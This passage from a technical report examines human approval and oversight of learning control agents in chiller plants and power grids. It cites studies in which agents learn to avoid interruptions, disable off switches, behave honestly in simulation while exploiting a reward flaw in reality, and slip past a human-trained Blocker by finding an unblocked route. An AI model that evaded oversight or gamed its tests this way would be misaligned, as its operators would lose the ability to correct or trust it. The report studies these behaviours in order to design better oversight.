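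The bonus for low energy use that they set to zero shows how much a shadow log can conceal. Their energy score compares the energy used, E, with a target, T:

energy score = −α(E − T) when E is at or above T

energy score = +β(T − E) when E is below T

If β, the size of the bonus, were positive, a closed valve that used almost no energy would earn about βT in every cycle. The comfort penalty might not outweigh this bonus, because it reaches its limit of −1 when the temperature is 2 °C from its target. The formula weights comfort at 0.4 and energy at 0.6, so the bonus would exceed the worst comfort penalty whenever βT was greater than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The agent would then do best to keep the valve closed however hot the room became. In a shadow trial, the existing controls would have continued to cool the room, so a reviewer would have seen comfortable temperatures throughout and could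 have caught the fault only by noticing that the agent kept proposing a closed valve.

### Actions missing from the logs

A longer shadow trial covers more weather conditions and equipment faults, but it still contains no results for actions that nobody tried. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) describes the general problem. A policy that learns from fixed records may choose actions that the records do not cover, and its estimates of their effects are then extrapolations. Common remedies are to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, to estimate the value of unfamiliar actions pessimistically, or to train several models and distrust the predictions on which they disagree. All three make the agent more cautious, but none provides results for the untried actions.

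Rule-based controllers make the gap worse because they repeat the same actions. In the chiller plant, a model trained on such logs could ignore the setpoints and still have a low average error. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one input at a time. In one test, they started from a moment when the chillers had a 42 °F setpoint, used the model to predict energy use with the setpoint half a degree higher or lower, and compared the predictions with what cooling engineers would expect. The predictions became more realistic after the team split the neural network into separate parts for different predictions, each with its own inputs.

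Logs can mislead even when the commands vary. Suppose that a room's temperature change depends on the incoming heat, h, and the valve opening, a:

temperature change = c·h − b·a

where c is the warming effect of the heat and b is the cooling effect of the valve. If the controller always opens the valve in proportion to the heat, so that a = k·h, then every record also satisfies

temperature change = (c/k − b)·a

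The log does not contain enough information to estimate b and c separately. If c/k is greater than b, a model trained on it would predict that opening the valve warms the room. Something similar happened in the hotel, where hot rooms and open valves occurred together in the records. For some units, the first simulator reproduced that pattern instead of the valve's cooling effect.

Small, scheduled changes to the existing setpoints, within limits the site accepts, can provide the missing evidence. Showing operators the agent's advice can also help, since an operator who accepts an unusual proposal adds a new action to the log. But operators tend to accept proposals they expect to work, so the results of accepted advice are likely to look better than the results the agent would get if all its proposals took effect.

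### GridOptions in a Dutch control room

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses a tool called GridOptions to advise its operators on dealing with overloaded power lines. The tool is not a reinforcement-learning agent, but operators must still decide whether to follow a computer's proposals. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which covered nine substations in an area where new solar parks had strained the 110-kilovolt network.

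The tool recommends ways to reconfigure substations, where power lines connect to metal bars called busbars. A switch called a coupler can join two busbars or separate them. Opening the coupler divides the substation electrically, which reroutes power. In the evening, operators check whether the next day's forecast flows would overload a line, including if any single component fails (the "N-1" test).

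The tool's full calculation has four main steps:

1. It estimates the flows for every relevant substation configuration and each period of the next day.
2. It discards configurations that would overload the grid and favours those that remain usable for many hours.
3. It combines the remaining configurations into plans for the whole day. Each plan has a cost that reflects line loading, the number of open couplers and the amount of switching. The tool repeats the search with many different weightings of these objectives.
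4. It groups similar plans, selects about 20 to 30, and checks them with the more accurate simulator that TenneT uses in its daily operations.

In early use, simple plans could often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. In one case, switching two substations in the morning relieved several hours of congestion. These figures come from calculated flows, so they describe what a plan should achieve if the forecast is right.

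### Several plans or one recommendation

A single best plan exists only if someone has already decided how much each objective matters. Suppose one plan keeps the most heavily loaded line at 92% of its limit but requires six switching operations, while another lets the line reach 98% but requires only one. The first leaves a larger safety margin, but the second causes less wear and gives staff fewer chances to make a mistake. The operator may also have information that the software lacks, such as which substation has a maintenance crew on site.

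GridOptions therefore presents plans side by side, showing the line loading, substations to switch and open couplers for each period of the day. The operator can open a plan to see the load on each line and the exact switches to move. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe this as giving evidence for and against each option, and expect it to reduce both over-reliance on the software and unjustified rejection of its advice.

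Other tools rank their proposals. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) demonstrates a learned agent that ranks possible grid changes in less than a second. The operator tests candidates in a simulator and selects one. A ranking is quicker to use when a line is already overloaded, but it reduces competing objectives to a single order, which makes it easy to default to the first item. A comparison of trade-offs is better suited to the evening check, when operators have time to weigh them.

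An adviser can offer several plans without including a good one. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds every plan that no other plan beats on all objectives at once, within set limits on switching and complexity. For one heavily congested day on the Dutch grid, the method took under three minutes, not counting the power-flow calculations. It found plans with little switching and no calculated overloads that were missed by an evolutionary search, which improves candidate plans by trial and error. The study did not compare the method with GridOptions, but developers could use it to check which plans a faster adviser misses. The method relies on simplified flow calculations that do not test voltage or stability.

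Too many plans can also overwhelm operators, who must understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before applying it. A new set every day would have left them little time to do so, and the full calculation was slow. In its first deployment, GridOptions therefore tested a fixed shortlist against each day's forecast. The developers planned to update the list perhaps once a month, after reviewing new plans with the operators.

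### Use and acceptance

Evidence on how operators use GridOptions is limited but fairly encouraging. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with all eight senior operators who used it at the time. Each worked through 11 small tasks. Four needed no help, two asked a question near the end, and two needed help more often. The average score was 90 out of 100 for task success but only 69.2 for trust.

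The tool scored 91.7 for usability and zero for workload, but only three operators rated it, and the researchers had chosen two of them for their excellent results on the earlier tasks. The test included no cases in which the tool gave poor advice, so it shows that operators can use the tool but not that they would notice a bad plan. It also did not measure how often operators adopt a plan in daily work, which would be the most useful figure for judging acceptance.

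For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed TenneT operators during parts of two shifts. The operators consulted GridOptions to compare its options with their own judgement, and cross-checked information between systems because they were responsible for the result.

One event illustrates the limits of advice prepared the evening before. The load on a line rose to 110% and then 120% of its limit, although the forecast had shown no congestion. An operator tested two ways of rerouting power, and neither worked. The operator then isolated part of the grid, which relieved the line but left that area without protection against another failure, and arranged for power producers to reduce their output. The cause was a facility that was producing 70 megawatts when its declared output was zero. GridOptions has no role in Koster's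 account of the event, and it could not have prepared a plan for this overload because its plans depend on forecasts.

Operators' rejections of advice can be as informative as their acceptances. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed proposed configurations to operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into constraints for the software. A chiller-plant team could do the same with rejected setpoints if the software prompts operators for a reason and someone reads the answers.

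### Conditions for a more autonomous mode

Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include a GridOptions developer from TenneT, want proof of reliability before operators adopt a more autonomous mode. A measure of uncertainty is one thing they find missing. Without it, an operator cannot easily tell a plan that depends on a precise forecast from one that would still work if the weather changed. Introducing the tool gradually also gives operators time to learn where it works well.

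Accountability is another reason to keep operators in charge. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the French grid operator RTE, argues that only people can reasonably provide the coordination, responsibility and explanations that running a grid requires. It also argues that operators should keep solving problems by hand, so that they don't lose the skills they would need if the assistant failed.

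Koster designed an interface that let operators direct each search for new plans. TenneT's lead engineer for the planning software questioned how much of that control was necessary, and thought the search should ideally run by itself once someone had set the right constraints. The software would then prepare plans automatically, while operators could still decide which ones to carry out.

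## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Official guidance often advises keeping people in the loop, but a site still has to choose which actions need their approval. An operator who compares grid plans once an evening has time to consider each one, but an agent that waits for approval can interrupt an operator every five minutes, and most of its proposals may be too minor to deserve attention.

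### When approval is worth its cost

Approval helps only when a reviewer stops a bad action, but it costs something every time. Six quantities describe the trade-off:

- p is the chance that the proposed action is bad.
- L is the loss if a bad action runs.
- d is the chance that the reviewer catches a bad action.
- c is the cost of the review, including any delay.
- f is the chance that the reviewer refuses a good action.
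- G is the gain lost when that happens.

L and G compare the action with what the plant would otherwise do, which usually means staying at its present settings. Without approval, bad actions cost p × L on average. With approval, only the missed ones run, and they cost p × (1 − d) × L. The difference, p × d × L, is what approval saves. Against that, the site pays c for every review and loses G whenever the reviewer refuses a good action. Approval therefore pays when

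p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × G

Solving for p gives the break-even chance, above which an action should wait for a person:

p > (c + f × G) / (d × L + f × G)

The table applies the rule to three actions in a chiller plant. The change of operating mode is a switch to "free cooling", in which the cooling towers chill the building's water without the chillers. The figures are illustrative, and a real site would have to estimate its own.

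| | Half-degree setpoint change | Chiller shutdown | Switch of operating mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the action is bad, p | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Loss if it runs, L | $20 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Chance of catching it, d | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Cost of review, c | $1 | $10 | $30 |
| Chance of refusing a good action, f | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Gain then lost, G | $0.50 | $40 | $400 |
| Saving from approval | $0.20 | $175 | $180 |
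| Cost of approval | $1.02 | $13.80 | $102 |
| Break-even p | 10.2% | 0.4% | 5.9% |
| Worth approving? | No | Yes | Yes |

The half-degree change is not worth reviewing even if the reviewer catches every bad proposal, because the saving would rise only to $0.40. The chiller shutdown is worth reviewing even if the reviewer catches just 6% of bad proposals. The case for reviewing the mode switch is less clear, because approval saves money only if the reviewer catches at least 34% of bad proposals. A site should test whether its reviewer meets that rate before relying on approval.

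A stricter reviewer may not improve the result, because d and f tend to rise together. A reviewer who refuses every mode switch catches all the bad ones, which saves $300 on average, but the review and the lost gains cost $390. The site would do better to let the agent switch modes without review, or to stop it from proposing switches.

The rule also treats each action as independent, but an agent's mistakes often repeat. If a faulty sensor made every half-degree change in a day bad, 288 losses of $20 would come to $5,760. A review that exposed the fault in the morning would save far more than $0.20. A site can guard against repeated mistakes by reviewing a few routine actions at random each day. Where a failure could injure someone, a fixed limit is better than weighing an estimate of L against electricity savings.

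### Hundreds of decisions a day

An agent that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, which would take 4.8 hours to review at one minute each. The hotel's 104 units produce almost 30,000 proposals a day. Reviewing those at the same pace would take 499 hours, or 21 people working around the clock. Google's operators complained about the effort that even the 2016 system's recommendations required.

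However, many of those proposals change nothing. The hotel's dwell guard holds each valve for three cycles, so a unit can move at most 96 times a day, which cuts the total to about 10,000. Agents for power grids limit their actions much more. Van der Sar and colleagues describe an "activation threshold" that developers have used in almost every competition agent since 2019, under which the agent does nothing while every line stays below a set load.

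Reviewing only the changes a controller proposes, rather than its decision at every step, greatly reduces the operator's workload. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best agent in one grid-control competition made an average of 23.5 changes a week, out of 2,016 steps at which it could have acted. An operator could easily review three or four changes a day if they came at convenient times, but most would probably come in bursts after a line had failed, when the operator was busiest.

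### Approvals that arrive too late

An approved action must still suit the plant when it takes effect, so the time to notice the request, decide and carry out the action must be shorter than the time the proposal stays valid. A proposal based on readings from 10:00 is out of date once new readings arrive at 10:05. Approving a small setpoint change at 10:07 would probably do no harm, but approving a chiller shutdown then could leave the building short of cooling if another chiller had failed since 10:00.

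The software should therefore give each proposal an expiry time and check it against current readings when the operator approves it. The site must also decide what happens if nobody answers. Keeping the present settings is usually safe, but not when the proposal was a response to rising temperatures.

On a power grid, an operator may not have time to review an action properly once a problem appears. In the simulated grid that Marot, Donnot and colleagues used, an overloaded line disconnects after about 15 minutes, but they judged that an operator should ideally have 35 minutes' warning to study a problem and make an informed decision. The agent therefore has to forecast overloads and request approval before they occur.

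Slow equipment can also require early decisions. In their earlier paper on an assistant for grid operators, Marot and colleagues note that switching a line is quick, while starting a power station can take hours. An operator must approve the start well before anyone needs the electricity. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that air-traffic planners, by contrast, balance traffic up to seven days ahead, which leaves ample time to review automated recommendations.

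### Five criteria and their exceptions

Few sites can estimate all six quantities for every action. Five properties of an action are easier to judge, though none is reliable alone.

Actions that are hard to reverse, such as shutting down a chiller that cannot restart for two hours, should usually wait for a person's approval, because a mistake does damage for longer. Even a command that is easy to reverse can cause permanent damage. An operator can reopen a valve in seconds and still lose the servers that overheated while it was shut. Small changes can also add up to a large one, as they can under the hotel's rate clamp, so a site can require approval once the total change since the last approval passes a limit.

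Serious consequences are an equally natural reason to ask for approval, provided that the reviewer can recognise a bad proposal. A twelve-part action may be dangerous only because of how a flow rate combines with the number of chillers running. If operators cannot see that, d is close to zero and approval adds almost no protection. A fixed limit or a check in a simulator would protect the system better. The list of actions that need approval should also state when they need it, because stopping a chiller matters little on a mild night with two spare machines but a great deal in a heatwave.

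If an action must happen within seconds, there seems to be no time to ask a person for approval. Engineers can instead approve the response in advance, as they do with a protection relay, but not if the agent works it out on the spot.

Mistakes are more likely in novel conditions because the agent has little relevant experience. The reviewer may also have little, so p rises while d falls, and approval may help less than expected. Mistakes can also happen when conditions look familiar. A temperature sensor that has drifted by 2 °F still gives ordinary-looking readings, which a novelty test would not flag.

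The agent's own uncertainty is the easiest signal to use, but an agent can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low. Several models trained on the chiller plant's old logs could have made similar predictions that were all wrong. High uncertainty is also not always a reason to require approval. The chiller-plant agent ran about 14 deliberate experiments a day. If such actions stay within safe limits, refusing them loses useful information and prevents little harm.

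A site can combine the criteria in a short written list of actions that need approval. The list might include stopping a chiller, changing the operating mode, moving a setpoint more than 2 °F from its last approved value, and any action proposed when a reading is outside the range of the training data. The site might rely on fixed limits and random checks for everything else.

### Approving limits or plans instead of single actions

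An operator can approve a range rather than each value within it. Suppose an operator allows the agent to set chilled water between 44 and 46 °F for a week. One review covers 2,016 decisions, so a careful review costing $200 comes to about ten cents per decision. However, the operator has to judge the worst combination of settings that the limits allow, not the typical one.

Approving a day's plan works similarly. The agent or the operator follows a schedule that someone has already reviewed. The weakness is that the plan relies on a forecast, which may be wrong. Someone reviewing the plan the evening before could not have known about the undeclared power that overloaded the Dutch line. Approval should therefore lapse when measured conditions differ from the forecast by more than a stated amount, and the plan should specify what happens next.

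A veto window lets an action run unless somebody objects in time, so its value depends on whether anyone is watching. If w is the chance that a reviewer sees the request before the countdown ends, the saving falls from p × d × L to p × w × d × L. With w at one half, the saving on the illustrative chiller shutdown drops from $175 to $87.50, which still justifies the review. At three in the morning, w may be close to zero, in which case the countdown only delays the action. Veto windows suit actions for which doing nothing is the greater danger, such as starting an extra chiller as temperatures rise, but stopping a chiller should require explicit approval.

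### Asking only when unsure

Another way to save people's attention is to let the agent act on most decisions and ask about the rest. The agent estimates the probability that its action is bad, and waits for approval if the estimate is higher than the break-even chance.

This helps most with actions such as the mode switch. Its break-even chance is 5.9%, so the agent could carry out proposals it rates at 1% and would ask about those it rates at 20%. For the chiller shutdown, the break-even chance is 0.4%. An agent would need thousands of past shutdowns to show that its estimates were accurate at that level, so asking every time is simpler. For half-degree changes, the break-even chance is above 10%, so the agent would rarely ask.

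If the threshold still produces too many requests, the site can raise c. When an operator can handle only ten reviews a day, each review takes the place of another, and c should include the value of the review that was displaced. With c set this way, the agent requests approval for the ten proposals where a review is most valuable.

Engineers can also train a model to decide when to ask a person, an approach called "learning to defer". Robotics has several versions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews methods in which a person corrects a robot as it learns. In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over and so has to watch all the time. In ThriftyDAgger, the decision depends on how novel and risky the situation is. *UniIntervene++* adds a second learning agent that chooses when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over as a backstop.

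Such a system relieves the operator of constant watching, but the site then relies on the second model to detect trouble. If that model fails to request approval, a bad action can run unseen, which is worse than the minute or so lost to an unnecessary request. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) sets a demanding standard for any program that decides when to ask. The program must either block an action that would cause a new kind of catastrophe or make sure that a person is overseeing it. For some settings, the paper also suggests a practical compromise in which the program blocks any action that seems to lead to an unfamiliar situation and sends it to a person, who can judge it later. This suits a chiller plant, which can usually stay at its present settings until someone decides, but not an overloaded power line, which needs a prompt response.

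### A competition with a limited supply of alarms

The French grid operator RTE has run the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, in which agents control a simulated grid. The 2021 edition, which attracted 100 participants, also tested whether agents could warn a human operator before failing. Marot, Donnot and colleagues designed it for control rooms where people stay in charge but cannot constantly supervise an assistant.

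Each agent ran a grid of 36 substations through 24 separate weeks, in five-minute steps. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. The agent could reroute power or change generators' output. It failed the week if any customers lost power.

At any step the agent could raise an alarm and name one of three areas of the grid. Alarms drew on an "attention budget", which stood for the operator's limited time:

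- Each alarm cost 1 point, and an agent with less than 1 point could not raise one.
- The budget recovered at 1.5 points a day while the agent stayed silent.
- It could never exceed 3 points.

An agent with a full budget could therefore raise three alarms in a row, and would then have to wait 16 hours for another. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure. Later alarms would have left the operator too little time for a study, and the organisers considered earlier ones not selective enough.

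A week without failure earned 100 alarm points, and a failure without a valid alarm cost 200. A failure with a valid alarm earned up to 100, according to its timing and location:

alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F

Here m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure, and F is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. Alarms made up 30% of the final score, and the cost of running the grid made up 70%.

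| | Xd_silly (first) | SupremaciaChina (second) |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Weeks completed without failure | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The two agents completed the same number of weeks, but Xd_silly used its alarms more carefully. It searched for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none. SupremaciaChina reacted to overloads as they appeared, using rules and a learned model that estimated whether an alarm was appropriate. In one week it raised its last available alarm 75 minutes before the grid failed, which was too early to count.

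Operators could not have depended on either agent's warnings. Six of the agents' seven missed warnings came only 10 minutes before the failure, often just after the opponent had disconnected an important line. False alarms were also common. Xd_silly's 24 runs lasted about 132 simulated days in total, so its average rate implies roughly 80 alarms, yet it flagged only five failures in time. Some of the other alarms may have marked real dangers that the agent then resolved, but an operator would still have had to investigate them.

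The agents were worse at locating trouble than at timing it. The published alarm scores do not fit the formula above, but they match a version that squares the timing term. If the scores were calculated that way, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area, while random guesses among three areas would have got about three right. Nine alarms are too few to conclude that the agents did worse than chance, but there is no evidence that they did better.

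Marot, Donnot and colleagues then tested why it is difficult to raise good alarms. They attached a simple rule to two different agents, which raised an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The first agent took no actions, and the rule gave valid alarms for 14 of its 24 failures. The second used extensive simulation to choose its actions, and the rule gave valid alarms for only 10 of its failures. When they added a check of what would happen if further lines failed, the figures rose to 21 and 13. The passive agent failed for obvious reasons, but the more capable agent had solved the easy problems, so its failures were on complicated ones. A fixed alarm rule may therefore become less useful as an agent improves.

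No operators took part in the competition, so the attention budget is an assumption about people. The competition tested how well agents can ration their warnings, but not whether an operator who receives one could save the grid in 35 minutes.

### Later versions of the alarm

A 2023 edition changed what the agents had to predict. They had to raise an alert when they might be unable to cope with a line failure in the next hour, whether or not one occurred (Artelys, *Artificial agents designed to run a power network*, 2024). This is a fairer test because nobody can forecast a random failure, but an agent can assess whether it is ready for one. It also resembles the N-1 test that grid operators already use.

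In the 2023 contest, the French software company Artelys scored 61.13 for its alerts, against 48.97 and 46.55 for the next two teams. The published totals fit weights of 60% for operation, 15% for the use of renewable energy and 25% for alerts. The runner-up scored higher on operation and renewable energy, so Artelys ranked above it because of the alerts. Artelys reports that it finished first, but van der Sar and colleagues list its agent second in their account of the contest.

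Training an agent to send good alerts remains hard. According to the documentation of Grid2Op, the simulator used in the competitions, the reward for an alert arrives only after a delay and is zero unless the opponent attacks or the grid fails. An agent may have to send many alerts before it receives any sign of whether they were sensible.

Work on the idea has continued in the European project AI4REALNET. *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* (Jones, 2026) reports that the project's grid assistant, AINETUS, became available worldwide in June 2026. AI4REALNET (2026) lists both reinforcement-learning agents and an alarm function in the assistant. The project also planned three open competitions for 2026, one of them on Grid2Op, but its call for interest, *AI Competitions*, gave no rules or scoring. A progress report on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes protocols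 for measuring operators' workload and trust, which would address the main gap in the 2021 competition.

### What overrides teach a learning agent

A frozen policy does not change when an operator refuses its proposals, but an agent that is still learning may. In its survey of robotics, *UniIntervene++* describes one method that treats the start of each human intervention as a negative reward and another that stores people's corrections as examples to learn from. These methods use human input deliberately, but overrides can also influence an agent unintentionally.

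Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* uses the example of a warehouse robot to show how human interruptions can distort what an agent learns. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip is then worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to protect it from the rain. Similarly, if cautious operators often cancelled a chiller-plant agent's chiller shutdowns, the agent might stop proposing them, or learn to propose them on the shift that cancels fewest.

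Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic methods that keep an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from each action in each state. After every step they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning target = r + γ × (highest Q available in the next state)

Sarsa target = r + γ × (Q of the action actually taken next)

Suppose the reward r is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the best next action is worth 10, but an operator imposes an action worth 2. The Q-learning target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the same as without the intervention. The Sarsa target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If the operator intervenes half the time, Sarsa's targets average 6.4, and the agent learns to avoid situations that lead to interventions. Orseau and Armstrong make a small change to Sarsa so that its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of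 the one the operator imposed.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa are "safely interruptible", meaning that despite repeated interruptions the agent comes to behave as if nobody would interrupt it again. The proof has conditions that would be hard to meet in a plant. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, which it cannot do if operators always block some of them. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore a stop request with a probability that shrinks over time. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, with its constant at the highest permitted value, the stop button would still fail about one time in eleven after 100,000 steps, which is almost a year of decisions made every five minutes. A plant needs a stop button that always works, even if the agent never learns the value of some actions.

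The result also does not cover planned interruptions or methods that search directly for a good policy. Before scheduled maintenance, for example, a good agent should cool the building in advance rather than act as if the interruption would never come.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to any case in which the executed action differs from the one the agent chose. In one test, an agent could perform a task in a simulation or in reality. Doing the task as intended earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 point in the simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever an agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a 3-point penalty. A separate test let agents disable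 an off switch.

| Method | Behaviour under the supervisor | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw, and the supervisor stops it | No |
| Sarsa with the modified target | Same | No |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Chooses the simulation, where nobody intervenes | Yes |
| Evolution strategies, which search for the policy with the highest total reward | Works honestly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality | Yes |

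The agent with the highest reward had, in effect, learned to pass the test and misbehave afterwards. Langlois and Everitt consider the first two methods arguably preferable, even though they produced agents with lower reward, because the supervisor could easily see those agents' faults. Site operators who judge agents by their simulator results should ask how the developer trained them.

An agent that learns nothing from overrides will keep making proposals that the operator has already refused, so the operator's workload never falls. It may also ignore changes that it ought to notice. In another test, the agent could drink whisky that made its later movements erratic, and agents trained with the methods that left the off switch alone drank it. The equivalent in a building is a damaged valve that no longer follows commands. Engineers therefore need to separate occupants' comfort adjustments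 and operators' reasoned refusals, which can go into the reward, from safety stops, which should stay out of it.

Accurate records matter as much as the choice of method. Langlois and Everitt's version of Q-learning updates its estimate for the action that the equipment carried out. If the log records the agent's proposed action instead, the agent will attribute the results of the operator's correction to its own proposal. The log should keep and mark every period with an override, because Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting them all is also likely to bias what the agent learns.

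### A person who blocks every dangerous action

Saunders and colleagues tested the most direct form of approval, in which a person watches a learning agent and blocks each dangerous action before it happens. They defined a "catastrophe" in each of three Atari games, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the "Blocker" then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

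In Pong and Space Invaders, agents with oversight caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well, while agents without it caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier Road Runner Blocker worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The agent had found that dying at the right moment let it replay an easy part of the game for more points. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this but missed it when the agent waited in the top corner of the screen. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20. Automated approvals in a plant are likely to have similar gaps. An agent that gains from a forbidden action may eventually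 find a version that the filter misses, long after the filter has passed its tests.

Agents never stopped causing catastrophes when they were heavily penalized for them but not blocked. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues found that an agent that had avoided the danger for a while gradually forgot the penalty as it kept learning. The attempts stopped only when they switched off learning and removed randomness from the agent's choices. An approval step for a dangerous action should therefore stay in place for as long as the agent keeps learning, even if the approver rarely has to refuse.

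The labour cost is the largest obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time to judge one action, ρ is the number of actions observed for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid the danger would attempt it only once in about 100,000 actions, and the same training would take 110 days. Good behaviour thus makes examples of bad behaviour expensive to collect. If one in every 1,000 of a chiller-plant agent's decisions were bad, collecting 120 bad examples would take 417 days and, at a minute per decision, 2,000 hours of review.

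The games were also easier to supervise than a plant. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment, so the reviewer needed no skill at the game. But an operator who approves a chiller shutdown at 11 a.m. has to predict whether the building will overheat at 1 p.m.

Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the labour, including having agents seek out catastrophes in a simulation first. Engineers could do this for a chiller plant without risking equipment. They would still need to confirm that the same actions are dangerous in the simulator and the real plant.

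## How well people check an automatic controller and take over from it

Approval and monitoring both rely on a person who can spot a bad action and then, if necessary, run the plant. Psychologists have studied both abilities for decades, mostly in aircraft, power stations and chemical plants. They largely agree that people are poor at monitoring machines that rarely fail, but they disagree about whether automating more of the work makes people worse at taking over.

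### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered process plants where a computer handles normal operation and a person steps in when something goes wrong. The argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify. The operator keeps the rest, which tends to include the rare and difficult cases.
2. Skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long spell of watching a computer, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Knowledge of how to diagnose faults fades too, because people retain it through practice and feedback.
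3. A feel for the plant's current condition takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.
4. Takeovers happen when something is already wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload, but has less skill and a heavier workload.
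5. Monitoring doesn't close the gap. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. If the computer also weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

Bainbridge concluded that automation gives the operator a job that only someone already controlling the plant could do well. The most successful systems, which need the fewest takeovers, may therefore require the most spending on operator training.

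The argument applies to some sites more than others. In most chiller plants, fixed rules already chose the setpoints before the agent was installed, so operators lose less practice than they did with the computers Bainbridge described. The rules can also take over again if the agent fails. Bainbridge recommended this kind of automatic response where shutting down is simple and cheap, which is not the case for a national grid.

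The fifth step applies to almost any learned agent. An operator can see that the supply water is at 45 °F, but cannot tell whether the agent picked the best of 100,000 candidate actions. Bainbridge thought that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they can follow and work at a pace they can keep up with, even if that makes it somewhat less efficient.

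The first operators of an automated plant usually learned the job by hand, but their successors will not have. A good first year with an agent is therefore weak evidence of how staff hired five years later would cope. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If scale builds up inside a chiller, an agent might keep adjusting the water flow so that temperatures look normal until it can adjust the flow no further. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor their own readings for unusual changes and to fail obviously, because people have trouble noticing a gradual decline.

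### Bias, complacency, vigilance and the out-of-the-loop problem

These terms describe different failures, though people often use them loosely. Suppose an agent proposes stopping chiller 1 while the oil pressure in chiller 2 is falling, and the agent does not measure that pressure.

- **Automation bias** is the tendency to rely too much on an automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The operator sees the falling oil pressure but approves the shutdown anyway because the agent proposed it.
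- **Complacency** is a failure to check, born of trust. The agent has been right for months, so the operator no longer opens the screen that shows oil pressure.
- **Loss of vigilance** is a failure of attention over time. The operator has the right screen open at 3 a.m. but, after an hour of steady readings, misses the drop. This can happen even to someone who distrusts the agent.
- **The out-of-the-loop problem** appears when a person has to take over. Chiller 2 stops, an alarm sounds and the operator responds at once, but doesn't know why the agent had changed the water flow or how to restore cooling by hand.

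Researchers do not always separate bias from complacency, and one lapse can lead to another, but the distinction matters when choosing a remedy. An oil-pressure alarm would help an operator who was complacent or tired. It would help much less if the operator had already seen the reading and dismissed it, and not at all if the operator did not know how to restart the plant.

### Does more automation make takeovers worse?

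In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) uses "lumberjack effect" for the trade-off in which more automation improves routine work but makes people worse at taking over.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means the result always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

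| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

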